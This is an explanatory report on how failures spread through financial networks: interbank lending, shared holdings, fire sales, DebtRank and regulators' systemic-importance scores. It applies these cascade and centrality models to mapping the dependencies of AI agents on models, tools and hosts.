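No pattern of links is best for every system. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) reports a result in which expected defaults are lowest with no links if large shocks are likely, but lowest with every institution linked to every other if shocks are mostly small.

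These results depend on how debt works. A lender loses money when its borrower does badly but gets nothing extra when the borrower does well. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this with models of industries that supply one another, in which good and bad shocks pass along links in equal proportion. In those models, a ring is as stable as any other network in which every node's links add up to the same total.

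### How many partners, and how much depends on them

The amount banks lend one another matters as well as the pattern. If each of the ten banks owed the others a total of 9 instead of 18, a loss of 15 in the complete network would bring down only one bank, because the other nine would lose 1 each, which they could just afford. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that increasing all debts between banks by the same factor never makes such a system more stable.

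*Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2014) models organisations that hold shares in one another, and it separates two meanings of "more links". Diversification is the number of other organisations that own part of each organisation, and integration is the total share they own. In the model, an organisation whose value falls below a threshold suddenly loses more value. For example, an airline that cannot pay for fuel has to ground its planes and then loses bookings too.

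Suppose that other organisations own a share *c* of each organisation, split equally among *d* owners. If one organisation's assets, worth 1, become worthless, each owner's holding falls by *c/d*. The owner's own outside shareholders bear a share 1 − *c* of that, so the owner's value falls by about

*c(1 − c)/d*

This counts only direct ownership. If an organisation fails when it loses 7% of its value and *c* is 50%, three owners would lose 8.3% each and fail, while four would lose 6.3% each and survive. With *c* at 10% or 90%, even two owners would lose only 4.5% each, because at 10% organisations barely depend on one another, and at 90% each one barely depends on its own assets.

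Damage is also limited when each organisation has very few owners, because the network then consists of small separate pieces. Elliott and colleagues prove, for one class of very large random networks, that a single failure can bring down a sizable share of organisations only if integration and diversification are both in a middle range.

A 2012 version of the paper reports simulations with 100 organisations, each half-owned by the others. As the average number of owners rose, cascades grew and then shrank. Elliott and colleagues put the dangerous range at about 5 to 15 owners, but they seem to have misread their own graph. Its points are numbered from 1 to 59, and the simulated averages were a third of an owner apart, so points 5 to 15 correspond to about 1.7 to 5 owners. That range fits the calculation above much better. The 2014 online appendix, which uses slightly different settings,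 also shows more than half the organisations failing at averages of only 1.5 to 2 owners.

Ownership also gives organisations a reason to rescue one another, which can reward them for being dangerous. In one of the appendix's examples, two organisations each own half of the other and are worth 10 each. The second will fail unless its value reaches 11, and its failure would cost 6 and reduce the first organisation's value to 8. The first is therefore better off giving the second 1 and keeping 9. If the second can choose how fragile it is and how costly its failure would be, its best choice is to need a value of 13 to survive and to make its failure cost 10, because the first will then give it 3.

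### What "robust yet fragile" means in finance

In 2009, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England suggested that links between banks absorb shocks within a certain range, and that beyond it the system flips to "the wrong side of the knife-edge". Acemoglu and colleagues confirmed this in their model, where the complete network is the most robust when losses are small and among the most fragile when they are large.

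Gai and Kapadia use the phrase in Watts's sense. What varies there is where a shock lands, while its size can stay the same.

In work on the removal of hubs, "robust yet fragile" instead describes a network that withstands random failures but not attacks on its most connected nodes. The complete network is robust yet fragile in Haldane's sense, but it has no hubs because every bank has the same number of links. Protecting the most connected banks would therefore have no special benefit, but larger surpluses would raise the loss the network could withstand.

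### What real banking networks look like

Caccioli reports that real interbank networks usually have a core of densely linked large banks and many small banks with few links, mostly to the core, so they are neither rings nor complete networks. In simulations, as in the percolation models, hubs make the system more resilient to random failures but more vulnerable to the loss of a hub. The system is more stable when hubs tend to link to small banks, while clustering makes large cascades more likely.

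As the previous section noted, simulations of defaults on real interbank data typically show little contagion. Theory offers some support for this finding. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young (2015) derived an upper limit on the probability of contagion that holds for any network shape. Acemoglu and colleagues object that the model leaves out outside creditors with a prior claim, which limits the size of shocks and therefore how far contagion can spread. This is a fair objection to applying the limit to extreme crises, but the simulations do not depend on the limit.

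Caccioli argues that regulators still worry whenever a large bank is in trouble because banks harm one another in several ways besides defaulting on loans, and that the evidence for these is stronger.

### Losses that arrive before a default

A loan loses value when the borrower weakens, even if the borrower has not missed a payment. Battiston and colleagues' DebtRank algorithm, as Caccioli describes it, assumes that when a borrower loses 1% of its equity, its lenders reduce the value of their loans to it by 1%.

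Suppose banks A, B and C each have equity of 4, and B has lent 5 to A, C has lent 5 to B, and A has lent 5 to C. If A loses 1% of its equity, B writes off 1% of its loan to A, or 0.05, which is 1.25% of B's equity. C then loses 1.56%, and A loses another 1.95%. The loss nearly doubles each time it goes round the loop. In general, the loans, each divided by the lender's equity, form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue measures how much the network multiplies a disturbance at each step. Small losses grow if this eigenvalue is above 1, and here it is 1.25. Without the loan from A to C, the loss would stop at C and the eigenvalue would be zero.

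Spreading loans across more banks can make a financial system less stable, contrary to the usual advice to diversify. Bardoscia and colleagues started with a sparse network that had no loops of lending and added loans at random, without changing each bank's total lending or borrowing. The system tended to become less stable, which they attributed to the loops that the new loans created. Their model assumes that a loan loses the same percentage of its value as the borrower loses of its equity. This overstates losses on loans to healthy borrowers, since a bank that loses 1% of its equity will almost certainly still repay. In a later version, small losses pass on less, but there is still a point at which the network starts to amplify shocks.

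### Harm without a loan

Banks that have never lent to each other can hold the same bonds. In a fire sale, one of them has to sell quickly, the price falls, and the others lose money, which may force them to sell too.

Rules that banks adopt for their own safety can make the financial system more fragile. A bank with assets of 100 and equity of 4 has assets worth 25 times its equity. If its assets lose 1% of their value, it has assets of 99 and equity of 3, a ratio of 33. To get back to 25, it must sell 24 of its assets and repay debt. A loss of 1 has led to sales of 24, which lower the price for every bank that holds the same assets. In the models that Caccioli reviews, banks that sell early to control their risk make the system less stable than banks that do nothing until they are insolvent, and the faster they try to return to their target ratio, the less stable the system becomes.

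The models of shared holdings resemble the default models in other ways. A bank is vulnerable if a fall in the price of one asset can ruin it, and large cascades again require a branching ratio above 1. One study fitted such a model to the 2007 accounts of American commercial banks and compared its predictions with the banks that failed between 2008 and 2011. This is a harder test than most models of contagion have had, and the model had some explanatory power. Caccioli concludes that the empirical studies of banks, taken together, find more contagion through shared holdings than through loans between banks.

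Shared holdings can also weaken several banks at the same time. In another simulation in the online appendix, Elliott and colleagues reduced the value of one organisation's assets by between 5% and 20% and gave every other organisation some chance of suffering the same fall. Even when that chance was low, the outcome of these small shocks was very uncertain, and often a great many organisations failed.

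Funding can disappear as well. A bank that lends for years but borrows for days needs its lenders to keep renewing their loans, and a lender that needs cash or doubts the bank may refuse. Trouble then passes from lender to borrower. The crisis in Allen and Gale's model starts this way, when every region withdraws its deposits from the others. A map of loans includes these links, but an analyst who follows them only from borrower to lender will miss the effect.

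### Several channels at once

These channels can do far more damage together than separately. A bank with equity of 4 can survive a loss of 3 on an unpaid loan or a loss of 2 on falling bond prices. If both losses come at the same time, it fails, and its lenders and everyone else who holds the same bonds lose money in turn.

Caccioli and colleagues tested this on the Austrian interbank network by simulating losses from defaults alone, from shared holdings alone, and from both together. When the banks' outside assets were similar enough, neither channel caused large cascades by itself, but the two together made the system unstable. Loan data alone would have suggested that the system was safe. They assumed that the outside assets were similar, so their results show what could happen in Austria but not how likely it was. Poledna and colleagues had data on both loans and holdings for Mexican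 banks, and they found that ignoring the interaction between the channels greatly underestimated losses. Stress tests that include investment funds and insurers similarly indicate that leaving out the assets these institutions share with banks can severely understate the risk.

A complete list of direct links can still omit the main way trouble spreads. Among AI agents, a rough equivalent of a fire sale is a shared tool that slows down under load. Each agent that gets no answer tries again, which is sensible for that agent but adds to the load and delays every other agent using the tool, even those it never exchanges messages with.

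## How can the nodes whose failure matters most be found?

An operator who can back up only a few nodes needs to know which failures would do the most damage. Researchers call a node systemically important if its failure would cause large losses elsewhere in the network. Some look for such nodes by scoring each node's position, and others search for the group of nodes whose joint failure would do the most harm. Economists simulate failures and add up the losses, while bank supervisors combine figures from banks' accounts into an official score. These methods can give different answers even for a very small network.

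### Seven agents, a tool and a model

Suppose tool server T supplies data to agent A1, and agents A2 to A5 read what A1 writes. Agents A6 and A7 run on model M2, and no agent reads their output. Links run from each provider to its dependents.

The simplest score is a node's number of direct dependents. A1 has four, M2 has two and T has one. This is the right measure if every failure stops after one link. Downstream reach counts every node that a failure could get to by following links, and is the right measure if failures cross every link. T reaches five agents, A1 reaches four and M2 reaches two. T moves from last place to first because its one dependent is A1, which four other agents read.

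Katz centrality, which the statistician Leo Katz proposed in 1953, lies between these extremes. It counts every route that leads away from a node but gives less weight to longer ones:

*K = βn₁ + β²n₂ + β³n₃ + …*

Here *n₁* is the number of routes with one link, *n₂* is the number with two, and so on. The weight *β* is between 0 and 1. With *β* = 0.5, A1 scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, T scores 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5, and M2 scores 1.

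| | T | A1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dependents | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Downstream reach | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Katz centrality (*β* = 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If a failure crosses each link with probability *β*, and only one route leads to each node, a node's Katz score is the expected number of other nodes that fail when it does. In this network, the score ranks nodes in the same order as direct dependents when *β* is below 0.25, and in the same order as downstream reach when *β* is above 0.75. An operator therefore needs to know how often failures cross a link to choose between the rankings. Where several routes lead to the same node, the Katz score counts that node more than once and overstates the damage. If the network contains loops, the score is finite only when *β* is less than 1 divided by the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of links.

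Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the way from one node to another. If *σ(s,t)* is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t*, and *σ(s,t|v)* is the number of those that pass through *v*, the betweenness of *v* is

*B(v) = Σ σ(s,t|v) / σ(s,t)*

added up over all pairs of other nodes that a path connects. A1 scores 4 because it lies on the only path from T to each of its four readers. T and M2 score zero because nothing in the map comes before them. A foundation model that runs every agent would also score zero unless the map included the model's own suppliers. Betweenness is therefore a poor guide to which failure would do the most damage. It is better at showing where to put a check. If A1's readers verified everything A1 wrote, they would be safe from its mistakes as well as from T's.

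The k-core of a network is what remains after repeatedly removing nodes with fewer than *k* links, until every remaining node has at least *k* links to the others. A node's core number is the largest *k* for which it remains in the k-core. Using core numbers to find dangerous nodes assumes that a cascade spreads best from the densely linked middle of the network, so a hub at the edge matters less. In the example, every node has a core number of 1 because the network has no loops. The same would be true of any chain of suppliers that only branches outwards.

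### Fallbacks and false answers

Suppose A1 has a fallback tool, F, which it calls whenever T does not respond. An outage of T then does no harm, provided F does not rely on whatever broke T. But T still has one direct dependent, a downstream reach of five and a Katz score of 1.5, because these formulas treat a provider A1 needs the same as one it can replace.

If T keeps answering but its data are false, which Doyle and colleagues would call failing on, A1 has no reason to switch to F, and the error can reach all five agents. T is therefore the least dangerous of the three providers in an outage but the most dangerous when its data are false. AI models are prone to this kind of failure. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, notes that a model whose accuracy drifts still returns answers on time and in the expected format, so monitoring that checks only availability will miss the problem.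 An operator needs at least two rankings, one for outages that counts an agent as failed only if it has lost every alternative, and one for false output that follows every link in use.

These scores also treat all agents as equally important. If A7 handles payments and matters five times as much as any other agent, M2's failure has a weighted impact of 6, while T's failure, even without a fallback, has a weighted impact of 5.

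### Choosing several nodes at once

Ranking nodes individually can mislead an operator who can protect more than one. Without the fallback, T and A1 rank highest by downstream reach. But A1 fails whenever T does, so losing both does no more damage than losing T alone. Losing T and M2 together affects all nine nodes.

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, asked how to choose *k* nodes so that a cascade starting from them reaches as many others as possible. They had marketing in mind, where a company might give free samples to a few influential people, but the same calculation identifies the *k* failures that would do the most harm. Let *σ(S)* be the expected number of active nodes at the end of a cascade that starts from the set *S*. Finding the set of *k* nodes with the largest *σ(S)* is NP-hard, so no known method solves every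 large case in a reasonable time.

They proved that a simple greedy method, which repeatedly adds whichever node increases *σ* the most, always achieves at least about 63% of the best possible result. In the example, it first adds T, which affects six nodes including itself, and then M2, which affects three more, whereas A1 would affect no more.

The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a node never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. Suppose the best set of *k* nodes beats the current choice by some gap. Adding all *k* would close the gap, so at least one of them must close at least 1/*k* of it. After *k* choices, at most *(1 − 1/k)^k* of the original gap remains, which is always less than *1/e*, or about 37%.

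Adding starting nodes has diminishing returns in the independent-cascade model. As in the percolation argument, a cascade spreads to every node that its starting nodes can reach through links that transmit, so a new starting node adds only the nodes that the others don't already reach. Kempe and colleagues proved that returns also diminish in a threshold model where each node's threshold is drawn at random between 0 and 1.

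The condition fails when thresholds are fixed and known, as in Watts's basic model. Kempe and colleagues showed that, in this case, no efficient method can guarantee any useful share of the best result unless P = NP. Fallbacks also break the condition. An outage of F alone affects only F, but if T is already down, losing F also stops A1 and its four readers, so F adds six nodes instead of one. Nothing would lead a greedy search that begins with single outages to pick T or F, however many agents relied on the pair.

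Kempe and colleagues tested their method on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by co-authored papers. In the random-threshold model, the greedy choice of up to 30 people reached about 18% more people than choosing those with the most links, and over 40% more than choosing those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. Many of the best-connected physicists were linked to one another, so choosing all of them was unnecessary.

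Choosing nodes by rank did even worse in an independent-cascade model with a 10% chance of success per link. One well-chosen node activated almost a quarter of the network, including most of the other hubs, so each additional hub added hardly anything. When more than 12 people were chosen, choosing them at random worked better than either ranking. These cascades were all simulated on a real network, though, and Kempe and colleagues set the probabilities themselves instead of estimating them from how ideas had spread.

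Their method is slow because it estimates *σ* by simulating each candidate set 10,000 times. *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time* (Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues, 2012) later introduced a much faster algorithm with a similar guarantee for the independent-cascade model.

Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal destroys the giant component. They give each node a score called collective influence:

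*CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) Σⱼ (kⱼ − 1)*

Here *k* is a node's degree, and the sum covers the nodes *j* at a chosen distance from *i*. Their algorithm removes the node with the highest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the giant component is gone.

At a distance of one link, a node with only three links, each to a hub with 50, scores 2 × 3 × 49 = 294. A hub with 15 links, each to a node with two, scores 14 × 15 × 1 = 210. A node with few links can therefore matter more than a hub if it joins other hubs together. On a network of Twitter users, Morone and Makse's method chose a set of nodes whose removal broke up the giant component. When they removed the same number of nodes using simpler rankings, including degree and k-core, 30% to 70% of the network stayed connected. The simpler rankings had to remove about 50% more nodes to break up the giant component. Most of the hubs were linked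 to one another, as among the physicists.

The theory behind the score is exact only for large random networks with few short loops, though Morone and Makse expect it to work on real networks that don't have too many such loops. The score also ignores the direction of links. On the seven-agent network, every node scores zero, because a network without loops has no giant component to destroy. Collective influence could suit a large population of agents that message one another in both directions, but it does not help with a short supply chain.

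### Adding up the losses

None of these scores measures money. DebtRank, which the previous section used to show how losses can grow before any bank defaults, is also a way of ranking banks. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, defined a bank's DebtRank as the share of the network's economic value that its distress or default would affect. The impact of bank *i* on its lender *j* is

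*Wᵢⱼ = min(1, loan from j to i / equity of j)*

Let *hⱼ* be the share of its equity that bank *j* has lost. At each step,

*hⱼ(t) = min(1, hⱼ(t − 1) + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ hᵢ(t − 1))*

where the sum covers only banks that first became distressed in the step before. DebtRank adds up the final losses, weights each by the bank's share of all lending in the network, and subtracts the initial loss.

Suppose that banks A, B and C each have equity of 4, and that B has lent 3 to A, C has lent 3 to B, and A has lent 3 to C. Every impact is then 0.75. If A defaults, B loses 75% of its equity and C loses 56%. Each bank does a third of the lending, so A's DebtRank is (0.75 + 0.56)/3, or 0.44.

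If A loses only 10% of its equity, B loses 7.5%, C loses 5.6% and A loses another 4.2%. The calculation stops there because each bank passes on its distress only once. Battiston and colleagues added this rule because a Katz-style sum can count the same loss each time it goes round a loop, so the total can exceed the value of the whole network.

Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in a second paper called *DebtRank*, pointed out that the rule can understate losses. In the previous section's example, where losses keep circulating, they add up to 30% of one bank's equity on top of A's initial 10%, compared with 17% under the original rule. Letting losses keep circulating made estimated losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large for 183 European banks between 2008 and 2013.

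Battiston and colleagues applied the original version of DebtRank to the US Federal Reserve's emergency lending during the financial crisis, which peaked at about $1.2 trillion. They focused on the 22 institutions that had borrowed the most. The average DebtRank of these institutions rose from 0.08 at the start of the crisis to 0.52 at the peak, when the default of a typical one would have affected about half the value of the network. Many could individually have affected more than 70% of it, although none held more than about a tenth of the assets.

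These figures depend heavily on a substitute for missing data. The loans between the 22 institutions were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues used the shares that the institutions owned in one another at the end of 2007. They assumed that at first no single default could cost another institution more than 20% of its capital, and then increased the impacts as share prices fell. The network never changed, so DebtRank rose because share prices fell, not because new links formed. Battiston and colleagues advise caution about the results, which are better evidence that thin equity makes every bank more dangerous than that any particular bank could have brought down half the system.

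DebtRank's correlation with a bank's total assets was always below 0.4, so a list of the biggest banks would have been a poor substitute. It ranked the banks in much the same order as three other network measures did, but only DebtRank rose clearly well before the peak of the crisis. For a supervisor, this early warning that the whole system had become more fragile might have been more useful than the ranking.

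When Bardoscia and colleagues simulated a shock to one European bank at a time, the banks that did the most damage were also the most vulnerable to trouble elsewhere. If this is right, extra capital for a few banks would both limit the damage they cause and make them less vulnerable. But the researchers knew only how much each bank had lent and borrowed in total, so they had to estimate the links between banks with a statistical model.

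*Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* comes closer to a test against real events. It ranks holders of government debt from the five countries at the centre of the eurozone crisis, and its simulations closely matched the crisis's timeline. The largest holders usually mattered most, but smaller ones also became important once the system was unstable. The match with the timeline supports the model as a whole but doesn't confirm any individual bank's importance.

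Measures like this can also guide policy. Caccioli describes simulations by Poledna and Thurner in which each interbank loan was taxed according to how much it added to systemic risk, as measured by DebtRank. The tax made large cascades less likely without reducing credit to the economy, whereas a tax based only on loan size did reduce credit.

Unlike bank supervisors, someone who runs AI agents could switch off a tool in a test copy of the system and count the tasks that fail, then switch it back on and have it return false data. This would measure how often each kind of failure crosses each link, which anyone using the formulas would otherwise have to assume.

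### How regulators decide

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, uses a score instead of a simulation. The score, described in *Global systemically important banks*, gives equal weight to size, interconnectedness, complexity, cross-border activity and substitutability (how hard it would be for other banks to take over a bank's services). These five categories contain 13 indicators, each measured as the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks.

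Suppose a bank accounts for 3% of the sample's size, 2% of its interconnectedness, 1.5% of its complexity, 2.5% of its cross-border activity and 7% of its substitutability. The Committee capped substitutability at 5% because it found that the category had more influence than intended on banks that dominate services such as payments. The bank's score is therefore the average of 3, 2, 1.5, 2.5 and 5, which is 2.8%, or 280 basis points. A score of 130 or more normally makes a bank globally systemically important and obliges it to hold extra capital. The *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025), published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, contains 29 banks.

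The score needs only each bank's own accounts, so supervisors can calculate it without knowing who lends to whom. For the same reason, it ignores how far a bank's failure would spread downstream. Two banks with the same totals get the same score even if one lends to sound borrowers and the other to banks close to default. The score is also purely relative, so it would not change if every bank doubled its lending to other banks, even though the system would be more fragile.

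Financial regulators now also designate some technology suppliers as critical. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's financial supervisors choose these suppliers and oversee them directly. The supervisors consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important the firms that use it are, and how hard it would be to replace. They also consider how much firms' critical functions depend on it, including through subcontractors. This last criterion is similar to downstream reach.

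In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in that system. The Treasury has to consider how heavily essential services depend on the supplier, and how many and what kinds of firms use it.

Either regime could cover an AI company. The first EU list, from November 2025, had 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models. It included no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though the supervisors revise the list every year. In Britain, Shelby reported in July 2026 that commentators expected major AI and cloud providers to be among those designated.

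Indirect dependence may be harder to find than to write into the criteria. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single company in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of it. The developer of a model does not know how others will use it, and a bank that buys a finished product may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in the chain.

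Replaceability is a sensible criterion for outages, since a supplier that firms can quickly replace does less harm when it stops working. It is a worse criterion for false output, because a fallback doesn't help when a supplier keeps running but gives wrong answers.

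## What should a map of agent dependencies show?

The seven-agent example had a full list of who supplied whom. Its rankings could still mislead, because the list left out A1's fallback tool and didn't distinguish an outage from false data. A map used for a cascade model has to include facts like these.

### Nodes and links

The map should show agents, models, tool servers, hosts and the chips inside the hosts. It should also show any model gateways, which are software that receives an agent's requests and passes each one to one of several models. The companies that deploy the agents should be included too, because they pay the bills and can switch an agent off. As in the Microsoft outage, leaving out a type of node hides the common shocks that come through it.

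Five kinds of link join these nodes:

| Link | Provider → dependent | When it acts | Outage | False output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on | host → model, model → agent | all the time | crosses at once | crosses at once |
| Calls | tool server or gateway → agent | at each call | crosses at the next call | crosses at the next call |
| Reads output of | agent → agent | at each reading | crosses slowly, since old output stays readable | crosses at the next reading |
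| Learned from (training or distillation) | dataset or model → model | once | does not cross | crosses in training and stays |
| Pays | customer → supplier | at each due date | crosses if the customer stops paying | rarely crosses |

*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) calls a link static if the dependent uses the source once and dynamic if it relies on the source in real time. The type of link determines whether fixing the source also fixes the dependent. If a tool server returns a wrong exchange rate, correcting the server corrects every later answer. If a model learned the wrong rate in training, correcting the source or switching it off changes nothing until the developer retrains the model. Hong and colleagues report that an early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had made up, because text generated by Claude 3 had accidentally got into the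 newer model's training data.

Payments run in the opposite direction to services. A company that rents computing power depends on its supplier for the service, and the supplier depends on the company for money, so adding payments to the map creates loops. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) suggests that analysts can study the flow of capital as a separate slice. One of its examples of a loop is circular financing, in which company A invests in B, B invests in C, and C invests in A. Separate slices are easier to read, but a cascade can cross between them. For example, a supplier that loses its largest customer may have to close a service that many other agents use.

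### Direction, strength and speed

The direction of a link can depend on the type of failure. An outage spreads from a tool server to the agents that use it, while an overload starts with the agents and reaches the server first.

A link's strength is the probability that the provider's failure causes the dependent to fail, and it needs one value for outages and another for false output. *Model Maps* doesn't include link strengths. *Directionality and node heterogeneity reshape criticality in hypergraph percolation* (2026) uses a simple theoretical version, in which losing an "anchor" node disables a whole interaction, while losing any other node only weakens it. For most agents, the model would be an anchor but a web search tool would not.

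How fast a failure spreads across a link depends on how often the dependent agent uses the link and how long it can manage without it. An agent that checks a price every minute can pass on a wrong one within a minute, whereas an agent that writes a weekly report gives its operator days to find the mistake. If an agent stores enough data to work for a day, a ten-hour outage at the data's source won't spread to it.

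### All suppliers or any one of them

Suppose two tool servers each work 90% of the time and fail independently. An agent that uses only one of them works 90% of the time. If its developer adds the other server as a second requirement, the agent works only when both servers do, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If the developer adds it as a fallback, the agent stops only when both servers fail, so it works 99% of the time. Both cases appear on the map as two arrows pointing at one agent, even though the added server makes the agent less reliable in the first case and more reliable in the second.

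Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, combine the two rules. Each firm in their model needs *m* different inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. If a supplier works with probability *r*, and the link to it works with probability *x*, the firm works with probability

*(1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ*

The suppliers also have suppliers, so the formula applies again at each layer. The paper proves that in a very long supply chain, the share of working firms drops abruptly at a critical level of link reliability if firms need at least two inputs and have at least two suppliers for each. With two inputs and two suppliers for each, the formula puts that level at about 84.4%. Just above it, about 79% of firms work, and just below it almost none do. If firms need only one input, the decline is gradual. The paper's arrows run from buyer to supplier, the reverse of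 the direction used here, so anyone merging maps has to check which way the arrows run.

A small drop in link reliability causes a sudden collapse only when chains are long. With five layers, lowering link reliability from 85% to 84% reduces the share of working firms only from about 90% to 87%. An agent a few steps from its model and tools is therefore more likely to face a gradual decline than a sudden collapse.

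These figures also assume that links fail independently. Suppose the two tool servers share a host that works 95% of the time, and each server still works 90% of the time overall. Because the servers now tend to fail together, the agent with a fallback works 94.7% of the time instead of 99%, while the agent that needs both servers works about 85% of the time instead of 81%.

A node may need more than one of its suppliers but not all of them. *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds rules under which a node tolerates losing a fixed share or a fixed number of its suppliers. A service that tolerates losing 30% of its hosts can lose three of ten or six of twenty, while one that tolerates three failures can lose only three in either case. Both rules set thresholds like those in Watts's model. The threshold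 is one failure for a node that needs all its suppliers, and the failure of every supplier for a node that needs only one.

An ordinary link joins two nodes, so it cannot record a rule about several suppliers together. A hypergraph can, because one of its links can join a group of nodes and carry its own rule. *The giant component of complex hypergraphs* (2026) shows that once some nodes have failed, the "all" and "any" rules give the same result only if every group is a pair. Ha, Neri and Annibale (2025), in *Connected components in networks with higher-order interactions*, found that when links have a direction, a set of nodes that can all reach one another can be smaller under "all" than under "any", but never larger. An analyst who treats every supplier as replaceable can therefore overestimate how much of a network stays connected.

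### Which model fits which failure

| Failure | Model | What the map must include |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Percolation on a directed graph | Whether each node needs all its suppliers or any one |
| False output | Contagion | How many sources an agent requires, and whether they are independent |
| Rerouted traffic | Load shifting | Capacity, current load and order of fallbacks |
| Unpaid debts between agents | Clearing | Amounts owed and money available |

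For outages, it helps to distinguish connectivity links from dependency links, as *Percolation in networks composed of connectivity and dependency links* (2011) does. An agent that loses a connectivity link, such as a message channel to another agent, may still get the same information through a different one. An agent that loses something it depends on, such as its model, stops working however many agents it can still reach, and so does every other agent in its dependency cluster, the group of nodes that fail together.

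The map needs a separate rule for false output from the same two suppliers. Suppose each tool server is down 10% of the time and, when working, gives a false answer 10% of the time, all independently. An agent that acts only when both servers agree can work at most 81% of the time, but both servers are wrong in only 1% of the cases where both answer. An agent that accepts whichever server answers stops only 1% of the time, but about 10% of its answers are false. Requiring agreement therefore makes an agent more vulnerable to outages and less vulnerable to errors.

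Load shifting depends on spare capacity, which is a property of nodes, not links. The 99% figure for an agent with a fallback holds only if the fallback has room for the extra traffic. If it does not, agents that never used the first provider can fail too.

Clearing applies only if agents buy services from one another on credit. In that case, the nodes should be the companies or accounts that owe the money, since a company can add funds when its agent's budget runs out. If agents pay in advance instead, an agent that has spent its budget stops, which causes an outage for anything that depends on it.

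### Losses that shrink and errors that multiply

In the earlier chain of three banks, equity absorbed 6 of the 7 lost, and the outsiders bore the remaining 1. When a failed bank has several lenders, they also split the loss.

If an agent writes a false figure and three others read it, each gets the whole error. If three new agents read each affected agent's output at every later step, the error reaches 9 agents at the second step, 27 at the third and 81 at the fourth, for a total of 120. A model that treats errors like bank losses, which are divided among creditors, would therefore predict that they die out when they could reach every agent downstream.

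Checking is the closest thing agents have to a bank's equity. If each reader has a probability *c* of catching the error and discarding it, the branching ratio is 3(1 − *c*), so readers must catch more than two-thirds of errors to stop the spread. Losses use up a bank's equity, but a program that rejects one false figure can still reject the next. Human reviewers are more like equity, because their time runs out.

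The contrast is not absolute. Bankruptcy costs can make financial losses grow too, and a summary may drop a false figure by chance.

Errors can also grow along a chain. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied a company that has to explain a decision made with other companies' models, and can do so only by combining its suppliers' explanations. They proved that, in the worst case, the error in the combined explanation grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations, explanations got worse as chains got longer and each model had more suppliers. The simulations used small neural networks and artificial data, so they show that errors can compound, but not how quickly they would among real agents.

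### The definitions proposed so far

Most published definitions of dependencies describe how AI systems are built, not what they need to run. In *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023), the nodes are datasets, models and applications, and each is linked to whatever its developers needed to build it. These links also show which organisations depend on which others. For example, Microsoft depended on OpenAI because Bing, Microsoft's search engine, used GPT-4. The graph listed no dependencies for GPT-4 itself because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its training data. An analyst tracing failures would need to know whether a blank like this means "none" or "unknown".

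Hopkins and colleagues define an AI supply chain as a directed graph of models and datasets, with links from each parent to the models and datasets developers made from it. They leave computing power for later work. They use the graph to describe hidden interactions, which occur when a developer can see only a few links upstream and misses connections between more distant ancestors. For example, a company might choose two models as each other's fallback without knowing that both were trained on the same flawed dataset.

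Cen and colleagues make organisations the nodes, which suits questions about debt and market power but is too coarse for outages. A single Microsoft node would fail as a whole, but Teams calls mostly kept working when Exchange Online broke down. Cen and colleagues also count competition as a two-way link. An analyst should remove these links before running a cascade model, since a company's failure doesn't normally bring down its rivals.

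A model map covers the ancestry of one family of models in more detail. Hong and colleagues distinguish 13 kinds of dependency, from training data to the use of one model to monitor another's output. Their map allows loops, such as a model that learns from its own output. It leaves out the applications built on the model. They also stop tracing at any website, commercial model service or other foundation model, partly because providers disclose little about what is behind these services. The shared hosts behind a service may be the most important part of a map of outages.

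*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives the closest definition of an agent map, written for banks. Its nodes are the agents a bank has registered, and a link runs from agent A to agent B if B uses A's output or calls A as a tool. An agent is blocked if any agent upstream of it has failed. Each agent has a risk score based on the harm it could do, its autonomy and its tools. A composite score adds 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one.

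In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others. One of the six had two direct suppliers, and the rule blocked it because of one, although the other was sound. The blocked agent's composite score rose from 16.4 to 36.4. The rule treats every agent as needing all its suppliers (an "all" rule), which is a sensible precaution against false output but too strict for an outage if the agent has a fallback. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the penalties themselves, and the score depends on how many suppliers have failed, not on how much the agent relies on each.

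This graph has no nodes for models or hosts, so it cannot show when agents share them. Instead, when an agent's underlying model changes, Narayanan and Nagaraj suspend the agent until it passes its tests again. If all 17 agents ran on the same model, one update would suspend them all, even though no path on the graph joins the four agents at the top.

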